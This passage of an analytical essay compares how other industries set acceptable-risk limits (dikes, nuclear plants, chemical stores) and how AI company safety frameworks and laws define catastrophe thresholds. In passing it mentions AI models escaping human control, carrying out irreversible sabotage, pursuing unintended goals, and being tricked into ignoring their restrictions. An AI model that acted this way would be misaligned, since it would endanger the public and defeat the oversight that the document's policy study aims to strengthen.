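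Comparison with other industries is less useful for a general-purpose model that answers questions for millions of people. Such a model has no clear equivalent of an hour of flight, and an hourly limit would again leave the total risk uncapped. A million copies running around the clock could each comply with aviation's limit and together still cause a catastrophe about every six weeks on average. Aviation regulators also had decades of accident data to start from, and they could check whether the rate fell. An airliner crash kills at most a few hundred people on board, and investigators learn from the wreckage. An AI catastrophe that has never happened before could kill far more people and might leave nobody alive to investigate it. Comparison with other industries can therefore show that a limit is strangely lax, but it doesn't identify the right one.

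### The cost of higher dikes

In 1953 a storm surge flooded the south-west of the Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. Three years later the Dutch mathematician David van Dantzig published a way to calculate how high the dikes should be. His method adds the cost of raising a dike to the cost of the floods that will still happen and finds the height at which the total is lowest.

Suppose that raising the dike costs k per metre, and h is the number of metres added. The yearly probability of a flood is P0 at the present height, and it falls exponentially as the dike rises, to P0·e^(−αh), where α measures how much protection each metre gives. A flood causes damage V, so the expected damage per year is V·P0·e^(−αh). To express all future years as one sum in today's money, van Dantzig divided this by the discount rate δ, the yearly rate at which future losses lose weight. The total cost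 is

C(h) = kh + V·P0·e^(−αh)/δ

Another centimetre of dike is worth building as long as it saves more than it costs. At the best height the two amounts are equal, which means that the derivative of C with respect to h is zero:

k − αV·P0·e^(−αh)/δ = 0

The flood probability at that height, P*, equals P0·e^(−αh). Rearranging gives

P* = kδ/(αV)

If raising a dike costs 100 million euros per metre, the discount rate is 0.02, α is 3 per metre and a flood would cause 20 billion euros of damage, the numerator is 2 million and the denominator is 60 billion. P* is then about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 30,000 per year. If the dike protects a city where a flood would cause 200 billion euros of damage, P* falls to 1 in 300,000 per year. The dike must then be 77 centimetres higher, which costs another 77 million euros.

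The target probability does not depend on the starting probability P0, which affects how much work remains. Two dikes with the same costs and protecting the same value should therefore end up equally safe, however neglected one of them is today. This reasoning influenced the standards later set in Dutch flood law.

The formula calculates the acceptable probability instead of assuming it, but its inputs depend on disputed judgements. V must include a price for human lives. The discount rate determines how much the safety of later generations counts, and lowering it from 2% to 1% halves P*. The formula also ignores who bears the loss. If a flood in a poor farming district would cost 2 billion, the same calculation gives a limit of 1 in 3,000, ten times looser than for the first dike. The farmers could fairly object that they get less protection because their property is worth less.

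For AI, α is the hardest value to estimate. Engineers know roughly how much safer a metre of dike makes a polder, but nobody has a comparable figure for spending on AI safety. To examine the effect of this gap, Jones (2025), an economist at Stanford University, ran 10 million simulations in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. He varied the extinction risk without precautions from 0 to 2%, and the effectiveness of spending from none to nearly complete. The best level of spending averaged about 8% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it.

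### Economic growth against the risk of extinction

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how large an extinction risk would be worth taking for economic growth. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year for as long as people use it, and each year of use carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. He calculates when people should stop using it.

The acceptable risk depends on how much people value their lives compared with what they consume. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption. A 1% annual risk of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gained from using the AI, so people should use it. As they grow richer, life becomes more valuable relative to additional goods. They should stop using the AI when a year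 of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the loss then equals the gain. If the extinction risk is 2% a year, the loss is 12% from the start, so they should not use the AI at all.

How soon they reach the stopping point depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. When γ is above 1, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

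| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Changing one assumption about the value of money moves the acceptable risk from 2% to 33%. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, a forum post about the paper, puts measured values of γ at around 1.5, for which Jones's formula gives a total risk of about 8%. Jones describes his yearly risks of 1% and 2% as completely made up, and offers the model as a way to understand the trade-off rather than as a source of policy numbers.

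His 2025 presentation also summarises a version with a one-time risk. The cutoff is again 33% when γ is 1, and 2% or less when γ is 2 or 3. But if AI would also halve death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, the cutoff is about 25% even when γ is 3. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra goods, such as a third phone, do, and for a person who wants to stay alive, death from cancer is as bad as death from AI.

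Population size cancels out of Jones's simple model because everyone shares both the growth and the danger, so the model would give the same cutoff for a village as for the world. Anyone who thinks the end of humanity is worse than the sum of the individual losses would want a lower cutoff.

The medical argument can also be stated in terms of the deaths that delaying AI would allow. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, postponing it by a year would mean 60 million more deaths. Counting only people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. This assumes that the cures would arrive at once and reach everybody. If the 10¹⁷ future lives estimated in *A critical look* are also counted, a reduction of less than one in a billion would justify the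 same delay. People who agree on every fact about AI can therefore disagree widely about how long to wait, depending on whether they count future generations.

### The Faust parameter and the problem of consent

Some people have named a cutoff without using a formula. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, defines his "Faust parameter" as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. He suggests it might be as high as 2%. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger. His separate estimate of the probability that the race to build generative AI will play a central part in human extinction happens to be about 2% as well. He favours continuing the research with extreme caution.

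AI Impacts, a research group, calculates in *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* that a 2% risk of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström warns against applying Aaronson's number to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

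Häggström places the cutoff far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages, but he doesn't give an exact figure. He notes that even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, a heavy toll for one product. But he hesitates to justify a prohibition by that calculation alone, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by vast losses.

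His other objection is that a favourable cost–benefit calculation cannot justify risking people's lives without their consent. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas an AI company that releases a dangerous model has not asked the eight billion people whose lives it may be risking.

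Medicine handles a similar problem with informed consent, but that solution does not extend easily to whole societies. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argues that consent in the medical sense requires a right to opt out. If everyone had that right, one person's refusal could stop any project that affects everybody, including most of the technology that has made people richer. In his wider work on the ethics of risk, Hansson argues that people have a right not to be exposed to danger by others, but that this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that also benefits them. Road traffic roughly qualifies, since most people who face danger from other drivers also benefit from transport. A race between a few AI companies would qualify only if its benefits reached the people it endangers.

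Supporters of rapid development can reply that delay also imposes a risk without consent, because patients who might have lived will die waiting for a cure. This partly answers anyone who assumes that inaction is always blameless, but it does not show that a company may decide for everyone else. Häggström concludes that such a decision needs democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. The objection about consent is therefore much stronger against a threshold set by a developer than against the same threshold adopted by an elected legislature.

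### The odds before the Trinity test

Arthur Compton's reported limit of three in a million for the atomic bomb tests has a disputed history. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked colleagues at Berkeley whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere by making nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to lead the Los Alamos laboratory, reported the worry to Compton, his superior. Hans Bethe, who later headed the laboratory's theoretical division, did the calculation and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", he recalled in a 1991 interview (Horgan 2015, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). The first test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

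The limit appears in a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces her wording, "more than approximately three in one million", and her statement that the calculated figure was slightly lower. In Horgan's summary of the same feature, Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. That number is a ninth of Buck's, and Horgan gives it as Compton's estimate rather than his limit. Buck's passage supports three in a million, and Horgan's version looks like a slip that swapped "three" and "one".

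It is less certain whether Compton meant the number seriously. AI Impacts points out that he lived for three years after the article and never disputed it, but his silence is weak evidence that he meant it. When a professor of radiation physics repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

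Physicists had used more cautious language just after the war. In a March 1946 article, Bethe called the concern about a chain reaction "very well taken". Time magazine quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In a 1946 technical report, three Manhattan Project scientists found that the reaction would always lose more energy to radiation than it gained. Yet in their last sentence, which Häggström quotes, they called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Jason Matheny, then the director of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, passed on an account in which the physicist Enrico Fermi put the odds as high as 10%. Matheny added that the reassuring calculations came only after the test. Bethe, however, dated his own calculation to 1942 and remembered Fermi taking bets on ignition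 as a joke.

"Impossible" and "three in a million" need not conflict, because they can describe different things. The laws of physics already ruled out the air burning, but Compton had to consider the chance that his colleagues had made a mistake, and no calculation could reduce that chance to zero. He weighed it in secret, on behalf of about 2.3 billion people. At his limit of three in a million, the expected death toll was about 7,000.

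In 2025, Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, worked with three students to define the "Compton constant" as the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reports that he put the probability of an existential threat from highly advanced AI at 90%. He wants companies to calculate the constant themselves, and hopes that a figure several of them agree on would create the political will for global safety rules.

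Compton's three in a million was a ceiling on acceptable risk, whereas Tegmark's constant is an estimate of the risk, which must be compared with a ceiling. If the estimate is 90%, the choice of ceiling makes no difference, because even Jones's most permissive cutoff is 33%. But if companies agreed on an estimate of 1 in 100,000, the project would exceed Compton's ceiling and fall well below Aaronson's.

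## Tying stricter rules to higher probabilities

After choosing a limit, a community still has to decide what to require of operators at each distance from it. The port town sorted ammonia stores by their estimated probability of disaster, but it could have sorted them by how many people a release would kill, or by something an inspector can measure, such as the tonnage in the tank. The choice matters because operators will improve whatever moves them into a tier with lighter rules and may neglect the rest.

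### Sorting by probability, consequence or proxy

When an inspector finds a fault at a reactor, American nuclear regulators estimate how much it added to the yearly probability of core damage and give the finding a colour based on that estimate.

| Colour | Added probability of core damage per year | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | The operator corrects the fault under routine inspection |
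| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Inspectors also examine the cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Inspectors look for wider weaknesses |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | Inspectors examine the whole plant, and the regulator may issue orders |

For example, a broken backup pump might raise the probability of core damage by 60 in a million for each year it stays broken. If the fault lasts one month, it adds a twelfth of that, or 5 in a million, and the finding is white. If it lasts three months, it adds 15 in a million, and the finding is yellow. Operators therefore gain by finding faults early as well as by preventing them. But the colour depends only on the increase, so an old reactor that was already ten times as dangerous as a new one gets the same colour for the same added risk. The regulator therefore needs a separate limit on total risk.

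Sorting by consequence requires no estimate of probability. American officials rate a dam's hazard potential as high if its failure would probably kill someone, whatever condition the dam is in. This approach suits hazards that nobody can predict. It gives owners a reason to store less water or keep people out of the flood's path, but not to strengthen the dam, because that wouldn't change the rating.

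Regulators can also tie stricter rules to a proxy that is easier to check than probability, such as the amount of a chemical on site. The European Union's Seveso III Directive, which covers major chemical hazards, sorts ammonia stores by weight. At 50 tonnes the operator must notify the authorities and write an accident prevention policy, and at 200 tonnes it must also produce a safety report. An inspector can verify the weight from a gauge and the delivery records. However, the operator of a 199-tonne store with corroded valves beside a school has lighter duties than the operator of a 201-tonne store with new valves on an empty headland. An operator could also get under 200 tonnes by taking smaller deliveries twice as often. Each delivery involves connecting hoses that may leak, so this could raise the probability of a release even though less ammonia is stored.

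Tests of what an AI model can do have similar gaps. Caputo and colleagues note that a model's abilities may be uneven, and that tests show only the least it can do and don't measure the harm that would result if safeguards failed. They would use capability tiers only where neither numerical estimates nor described scenarios work. They suggest numerical estimates may suit cybersecurity, because minor AI-assisted attacks will probably come before major ones and existing reporting systems will record many of them.

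### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts protective equipment by how much risk it has to remove. Engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without the equipment and divide that by the frequency they can tolerate. The result determines the equipment's safety integrity level (SIL).

| Level | Required risk reduction | Probability of failing when needed |
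|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

These figures apply to equipment that is rarely needed, such as an automatic valve that stops the port town's tank from overfilling. If the tank would otherwise overfill and kill 100 people once in 50 years, the valve must cut the risk by a factor of 2,000 to meet the limit of 1 in 100,000 a year, which puts it in SIL 3. A SIL 3 valve could still miss the limit, because one that fails once in 1,000 uses would leave a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year, twice what is allowed.

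Higher levels also require stricter design methods and more independent assessors, which helps with software faults that testing may not reveal. The operator can reduce the required level by making overfilling rarer, for instance with a slower pump. But each level applies to only one protective function. If a plant had 20 such functions, and each left a separate risk of 1 in 100,000, the total risk would be about 1 in 5,000.

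### Britain's three regions

Britain's tolerability scheme combines fixed limits with a duty that grows stronger as risk rises. It originated in the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose 1986 report recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), a revision of its first response, explains how it chose the numbers. A yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, so HSE made it the limit for workers. It set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It called risks below 1 in a million, roughly the risk of electrocution at home, broadly acceptable.

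All three figures describe individual risk, so they don't cap the probability of a disaster, but a community could divide disaster probabilities into the same three regions. Above the upper limit, an operator must reduce the risk even if the cost puts it out of business. Below the lower limit, the regulator need not ask for further improvement. Between the two, the ALARP duty applies, and the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. ONR, the nuclear regulator, considers time and trouble as well as money when making this comparison.

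In the port town, a store with a 1 in 200,000 chance of disaster each year falls in the middle region. A leak detector would halve that probability. If a disaster would kill 100 people, the detector would prevent 0.00025 expected deaths a year, or 0.01 over a working life of 40 years. If the town values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £20,000. An ordinary cost–benefit test would reject a detector that costs £80,000. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than ten times the benefit, the operator must buy it, because the ceiling is £200,000. If it means more than three times, the ceiling is £60,000 and the operator can refuse.

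HSE expects proportionately more spending the closer a risk is to the upper limit, so the multiple should shrink as the store becomes safer. But British law does not define gross disproportion. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promises to define it in legislation and aims to finalise the change by the end of 2026. Koessler and colleagues report that critics of ALARP consider it vague and blame it for excessive caution and stifling innovation. A fixed multiple would make the duty more predictable, but using the same one for every risk would remove the extra pressure to reduce risks near the limit.

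HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for all large plants but also set a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations, because modern designs could achieve it. This lets standards tighten as technology improves without closing every older plant. But an owner may keep a more dangerous plant running because its replacement would have to meet the stricter figure. Periodic safety reviews partly correct this, since owners must compare old reactors with modern standards and make any improvements that are reasonably practicable given the reactors' remaining life.

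### From a risk limit to a capability limit

For AI, Koessler and colleagues mainly recommend using a probability limit indirectly, to help decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards. A hypothetical example shows the arithmetic.

A country decides that no AI model may add more than 1 in 1,000 to the yearly probability of a cyberattack on hospitals that kills 100 or more people. Its analysts then model the route to harm. They estimate that 50 criminal groups a year would use such a model to attack hospitals, that 1% of them would get into a network without AI help, and that one break-in in 1,000 would kill 100 people. If the model raises the share of groups that get in from 1% to s, the added probability is approximately

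50 × (s − 0.01) × 0.001

The analysts next look for the capability level at which this result reaches the limit. They ask security experts how a model's score on a set of hacking tasks would affect the groups' success.

| Score on the test | Groups that get in | Added probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | None |
| 40% | 2% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 50% | 3% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 70% | 6% | 1 in 400 |

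The capability threshold is therefore a score of 50%. A new model scores 70%, so its developer must add safeguards before releasing it. Identity checks would keep out 30 of the 50 groups, which would lower the added probability to 1 in 1,000. Monitoring that blocks half of the remaining 20 groups would lower it to 1 in 2,000, and the developer could then release the model.

That last figure assumes monitoring works equally well against every group, but the groups that can forge an identity are probably also better at hiding what they do. If monitoring stops only two of those 20 groups, the added probability is about 1 in 1,100, just under the limit. The threshold also depends on conditions outside the model. If 150 groups attack instead of 50, the added probability with the original safeguards is about 1 in 670, which exceeds the limit even though the test score has not changed.

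Changing one uncertain input can move the capability threshold a long way. If one break-in in 100 were fatal on this scale, rather than one in 1,000, the threshold would fall from a score of 50% to about 24%. Koessler and colleagues suggest testing how sensitive the result is to such inputs, and using data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve them. They would use the probability limit to inform the capability threshold but not to determine it, because the estimates are still unreliable.

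The calculation still has an advantage over asking only whether a model could cause a disaster. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered that possibility, which can produce limits that are too strict. In the example, a model scoring 40% could help a criminal, but it adds only half the permitted risk. Skipping the calculation can also leave limits for different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, at very different levels of risk without anyone intending it.

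### Cliffs at the boundary

A cliff effect occurs when a tiny change in the estimate causes a large change in duties. In the port town, a store at 1 in 101,000 may open with a second wall and regular drills, while a store at 1 in 99,000 must stay closed. The two probabilities differ by about 2%, far less than any analyst could reliably detect.

The cliff also lets an operator gain a lot from a slightly low estimate. An operator whose honest estimate is 1 in 90,000 needs to cut it by only 10% to open the store. It could do this by buying better valves, or by paying a consultant to assume slightly calmer winds or a faster evacuation. Koessler and colleagues count the incentive to produce low estimates among the main objections to risk thresholds. An independent estimate helps if the operator cannot choose the assessor who gives the lowest number.

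The town could also make its bands overlap, closing a store whose risk rose above 1 in 100,000 but letting it reopen only once the risk fell below 1 in 200,000. The operator at 1 in 90,000 would then have to cut its estimate by 55%, which is hard to achieve by adjusting a few assumptions. Overlapping bands would be somewhat unfair, because two identical stores at 1 in 150,000 could have different duties if one had previously crossed the limit.

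Another answer is to use smaller steps. In its proposed new safety principles, ONR (2026) expects the depth of an operator's safety demonstration to increase with the risk. The town could likewise require more evidence and more frequent inspections for a store near the limit than for one in the middle of the band, so that crossing the limit would change less. The rules would still change abruptly at the point where the town prohibits the store altogether.

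### Limits that become targets

An operator can also treat a limit as permission to go right up to it. If the only rule is to keep the risk under 1 in 100,000, a company that could reduce it to 1 in a million for a modest sum has no reason to do so. ALARP removes that permission, as in HSE's approach to asbestos, lead and radioactive materials, which sets a just-tolerable exposure and legally requires employers to reduce exposure further where they reasonably can.

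Under ALARP, though, the lower boundary can become a target. The UK government argues that this has happened with radiation, where ONR's guidance set a public dose target of 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 mSv a year from all sources. By HSE's 1992 figures, a dose of 1 mSv a year carries a 1 in 20,000 yearly risk of death, so 0.02 mSv carries a risk of one in a million, the edge of the broadly acceptable region. The government says the target led regulators to demand expensive upgrades with no health benefit.

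ONR now proposes to raise the figure to 0.1 mSv, which on the same conversion is a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year. It would also rename such figures "regulatory focus levels", to make clear that they are guides to where inspectors should focus, not targets for operators. Once a plant meets the level, inspectors should not ask for more.

The government's claim of no health benefit is too strong, because the government still makes the standard assumption that harm rises in proportion to dose. On that assumption, cutting the dose from 0.1 to 0.02 mSv for 1,000 people would prevent about one death every 250 years. The better argument is that the money could save more lives elsewhere. 39 Essex Chambers, a barristers' chambers, warns in *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* that treating caution as inefficiency shifts the baseline for judging what is proportionate. The dispute is unresolved.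 A government-appointed panel was due to clarify the boundaries by June 2026, but in late September Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

### Duties that leave the risk unchanged

Some duties cost money without reducing the risk that triggered them. The UK government complains that nuclear safety cases, the documents in which operators explain how they control hazards, have become too detailed and serve mainly to satisfy regulators. The extra detail does not make the equipment more reliable, and writing it may take engineers away from maintenance.

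The town can check each of its duties by asking what it changes. A second containment wall lowers the probability that a leak kills 100 people, and so do drills if they get residents away in time. An independent check can reveal that the store belongs in a stricter tier, though it does not alter the tank. Registration helps only if someone uses the records, for example to plan an evacuation. Similarly, Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing an AI risk threshold could require a company to notify its board or a regulator. The notice can reduce the risk if the recipient can stop the release, but otherwise it may change nothing.

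### A charge or liability instead of steps

A continuous charge would avoid the abrupt change in rules at a tier boundary by making the operator pay for expected harm. If a disaster at the store would kill 100 people and the town values each life at £2 million, the damage is £200 million. At a probability of 1 in 200,000 a year, the charge is £1,000 a year. Every reduction in risk lowers the charge, and halving the risk saves the operator £500 a year. Understating the risk by 10% saves only £100 a year, whereas under the tier system it could determine whether the store opens.

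The charge is too low to produce the same precautions as ALARP. The £80,000 leak detector would save the operator only £20,000 in charges over 40 years, so the operator would not buy it. The town could multiply the charge by ten to restore the incentive, but it would then have to defend that multiple just as it would under ALARP.

Liability makes the operator pay for the damage after a disaster, so the town needs no probability estimate beforehand. But a company with assets of £20 million can pay only a tenth of a £200 million claim, so its owners have little reason to prevent the rest of the damage. Compulsory insurance for the full amount would help, since the insurer would charge for the risk and could insist on safer equipment. But no insurer could cover human extinction, and there would be no survivors to compensate. For disasters on that scale, a community would still need a probability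 limit above which it bans the activity, even if it charges for risks below that limit.

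## How far AI rules and company policies use such thresholds

The port town's rule sets a figure of 100 deaths for the disaster and 1 in 100,000 per year for its acceptable probability. About half of the main laws and company policies on advanced AI give a figure for the disaster. None of those compared here gives one for the acceptable probability, which they either describe with a word such as "acceptable" or "intolerable" or leave out. Most of them sort AI models into tiers, but the tiers depend on what a model can do.

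### The promise in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few more joined later. They promised to define thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The terms, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, allow a company to define its thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. A company can therefore keep the promise without estimating any probability, though outsiders should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

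At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union announced that they would define such thresholds themselves before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but they had defined none by the time it ended. Some companies did publish the policies they had promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found 12 published policies and lists six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that had published none.

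### Anthropic's move from numbers to words

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defined a catastrophe in the first version of its policy (September 2023) as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objected that nobody had justified these figures. A developer could argue for a higher death toll to get its system into a lower tier, and whoever sets the figure also makes a judgement about the value of human life. She also pointed out that several models, each below the cutoff, might together cause a catastrophe.

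In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic aimed to keep catastrophic risk at "an acceptable level" and committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next tier, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

The version in force since July 2026 has neither the death toll nor the unconditional pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. It has four capability thresholds:

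- helping people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones
- being trusted with so much access that a model could carry out sabotage with irreversible effects
- automating research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself

For each threshold, the policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk "reliably low". Anthropic does not commit unconditionally to the industry-wide recommendations, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But if it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it promises to delay its work until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

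The policy still contains precise figures, but they describe capabilities. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Progress at twice the normal rate can also count, if automation is a plausible cause. If a normal year's improvements were equivalent to nine times as much computing power, a year at double the rate would be equivalent to 81 times as much. Anyone with the right data could check these conditions, but the conditions don't give the probability that a model past the threshold causes a catastrophe.

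Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the risk that remains from each threat after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic states its conclusions in words. In February 2026, for example, it judged the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible. One reader could take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 per year and another 1 in 10 million. The port town would close a store at the first figure and require little more than registration at the second.

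### OpenAI's two definitions of disaster

OpenAI has two policies with different severity cutoffs. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage on a similar scale. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, includes the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An accident that killed 500 people would meet the newer policy's cutoff, but its death toll alone would not meet the older one's. OpenAI (2026) describes the older document as the foundation of its approach and the newer one as an account of how its practices meet the law.

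The newer document sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. The top cyber tier includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm in these three categories. It won't release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but it doesn't publish a limit that anyone could compare with the estimates. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 policy, found that the policy also mostly doesn't specify how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and therefore concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment".

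A capability tier can still have serious consequences even if no probability is attached to it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It placed Astra in the critical tier on 1 September, and two days later it began a limited release in which only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

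OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard is cautious because the company doesn't wait for direct evidence that a model has the capability. But the standard could be met whether the chance that Astra had the capability was 5% or 50%. The probability of a disaster would also depend on who gets access to the model and what they do with it.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the policy defines neither heightened risk nor severe harm. For misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, Google DeepMind calls its levels exploratory and deliberately attaches no criteria for accepting the risk. The policy is more specific about security, linking capability levels to published grades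 of protection against theft and explaining why stealing a model at each level would be dangerous.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does give a severity cutoff for misuse: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But it removed other numbers. An early draft of its policy contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final policy, published in August, left them out. There may have been good reasons for the change, but the company could not have made it so quietly if a regulator had set the thresholds.

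### How the policies scored on risk tolerance

SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the 12 policies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria come from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion belongs to one of four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. One or two researchers gave the first scores, from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and two others checked them for consistency.

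Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores for defining a risk tolerance, or maximum acceptable risk, were among the lowest.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the company define its risk tolerance? | Meta 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13%, and almost all others below 10% |
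| Does it at least describe the tolerance in words? | Meta 75%, xAI 50%, Google DeepMind 10% |
| Does it combine severity with probability? | No company scored above 10% |
| Did it seek outside guidance when setting the tolerance? | Almost all scored 0% |

Meta did best because it names the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. NVIDIA and Cohere consider likelihood but set no limit on it. NVIDIA scores risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, but does not appear to apply the formula to particular scenarios. Cohere rates the likelihood of different harms from low to very high.

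No company scored above 10% for measurable safeguard targets, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Without that figure, an outsider cannot repeat a calculation like the hospital example, where the added risk depended on how many criminal groups the safeguards stopped.

The scores cover only what companies promise in these policies, not how they behave. A company with a strict internal limit that it never published would score zero, while one that published a reckless limit could score well. SaferAI based the benchmark on its own staff's earlier work and helped write the policy of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy. These limitations affect the rankings more than the finding about probability, which readers can check in the policies themselves.

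### What the laws fix

The European Union regulates how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models decide what risk is acceptable, but lets them choose the level. Its AI Act doesn't cap the probability or severity of harm from these models. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, they define risk tiers for each systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk from these models. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Including risk estimates in the definitions is optional. Developers must also leave a safety margin, and they may proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable.

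California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) sets the severity cutoff that OpenAI's newer policy follows, but the law counts serious injuries as well as deaths. It covers only risks that are "foreseeable and material". Large developers must publish a policy explaining how they decide whether a model could pose such a risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own policy, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

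Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise little. If a developer wrote that it would keep the yearly probability of disaster below 1 in 100,000, a court could compare that figure with the company's internal estimates. A promise to keep risk at "acceptable levels" is much harder to break. The law could avoid this problem by setting a probability limit or requiring every large developer to state one.

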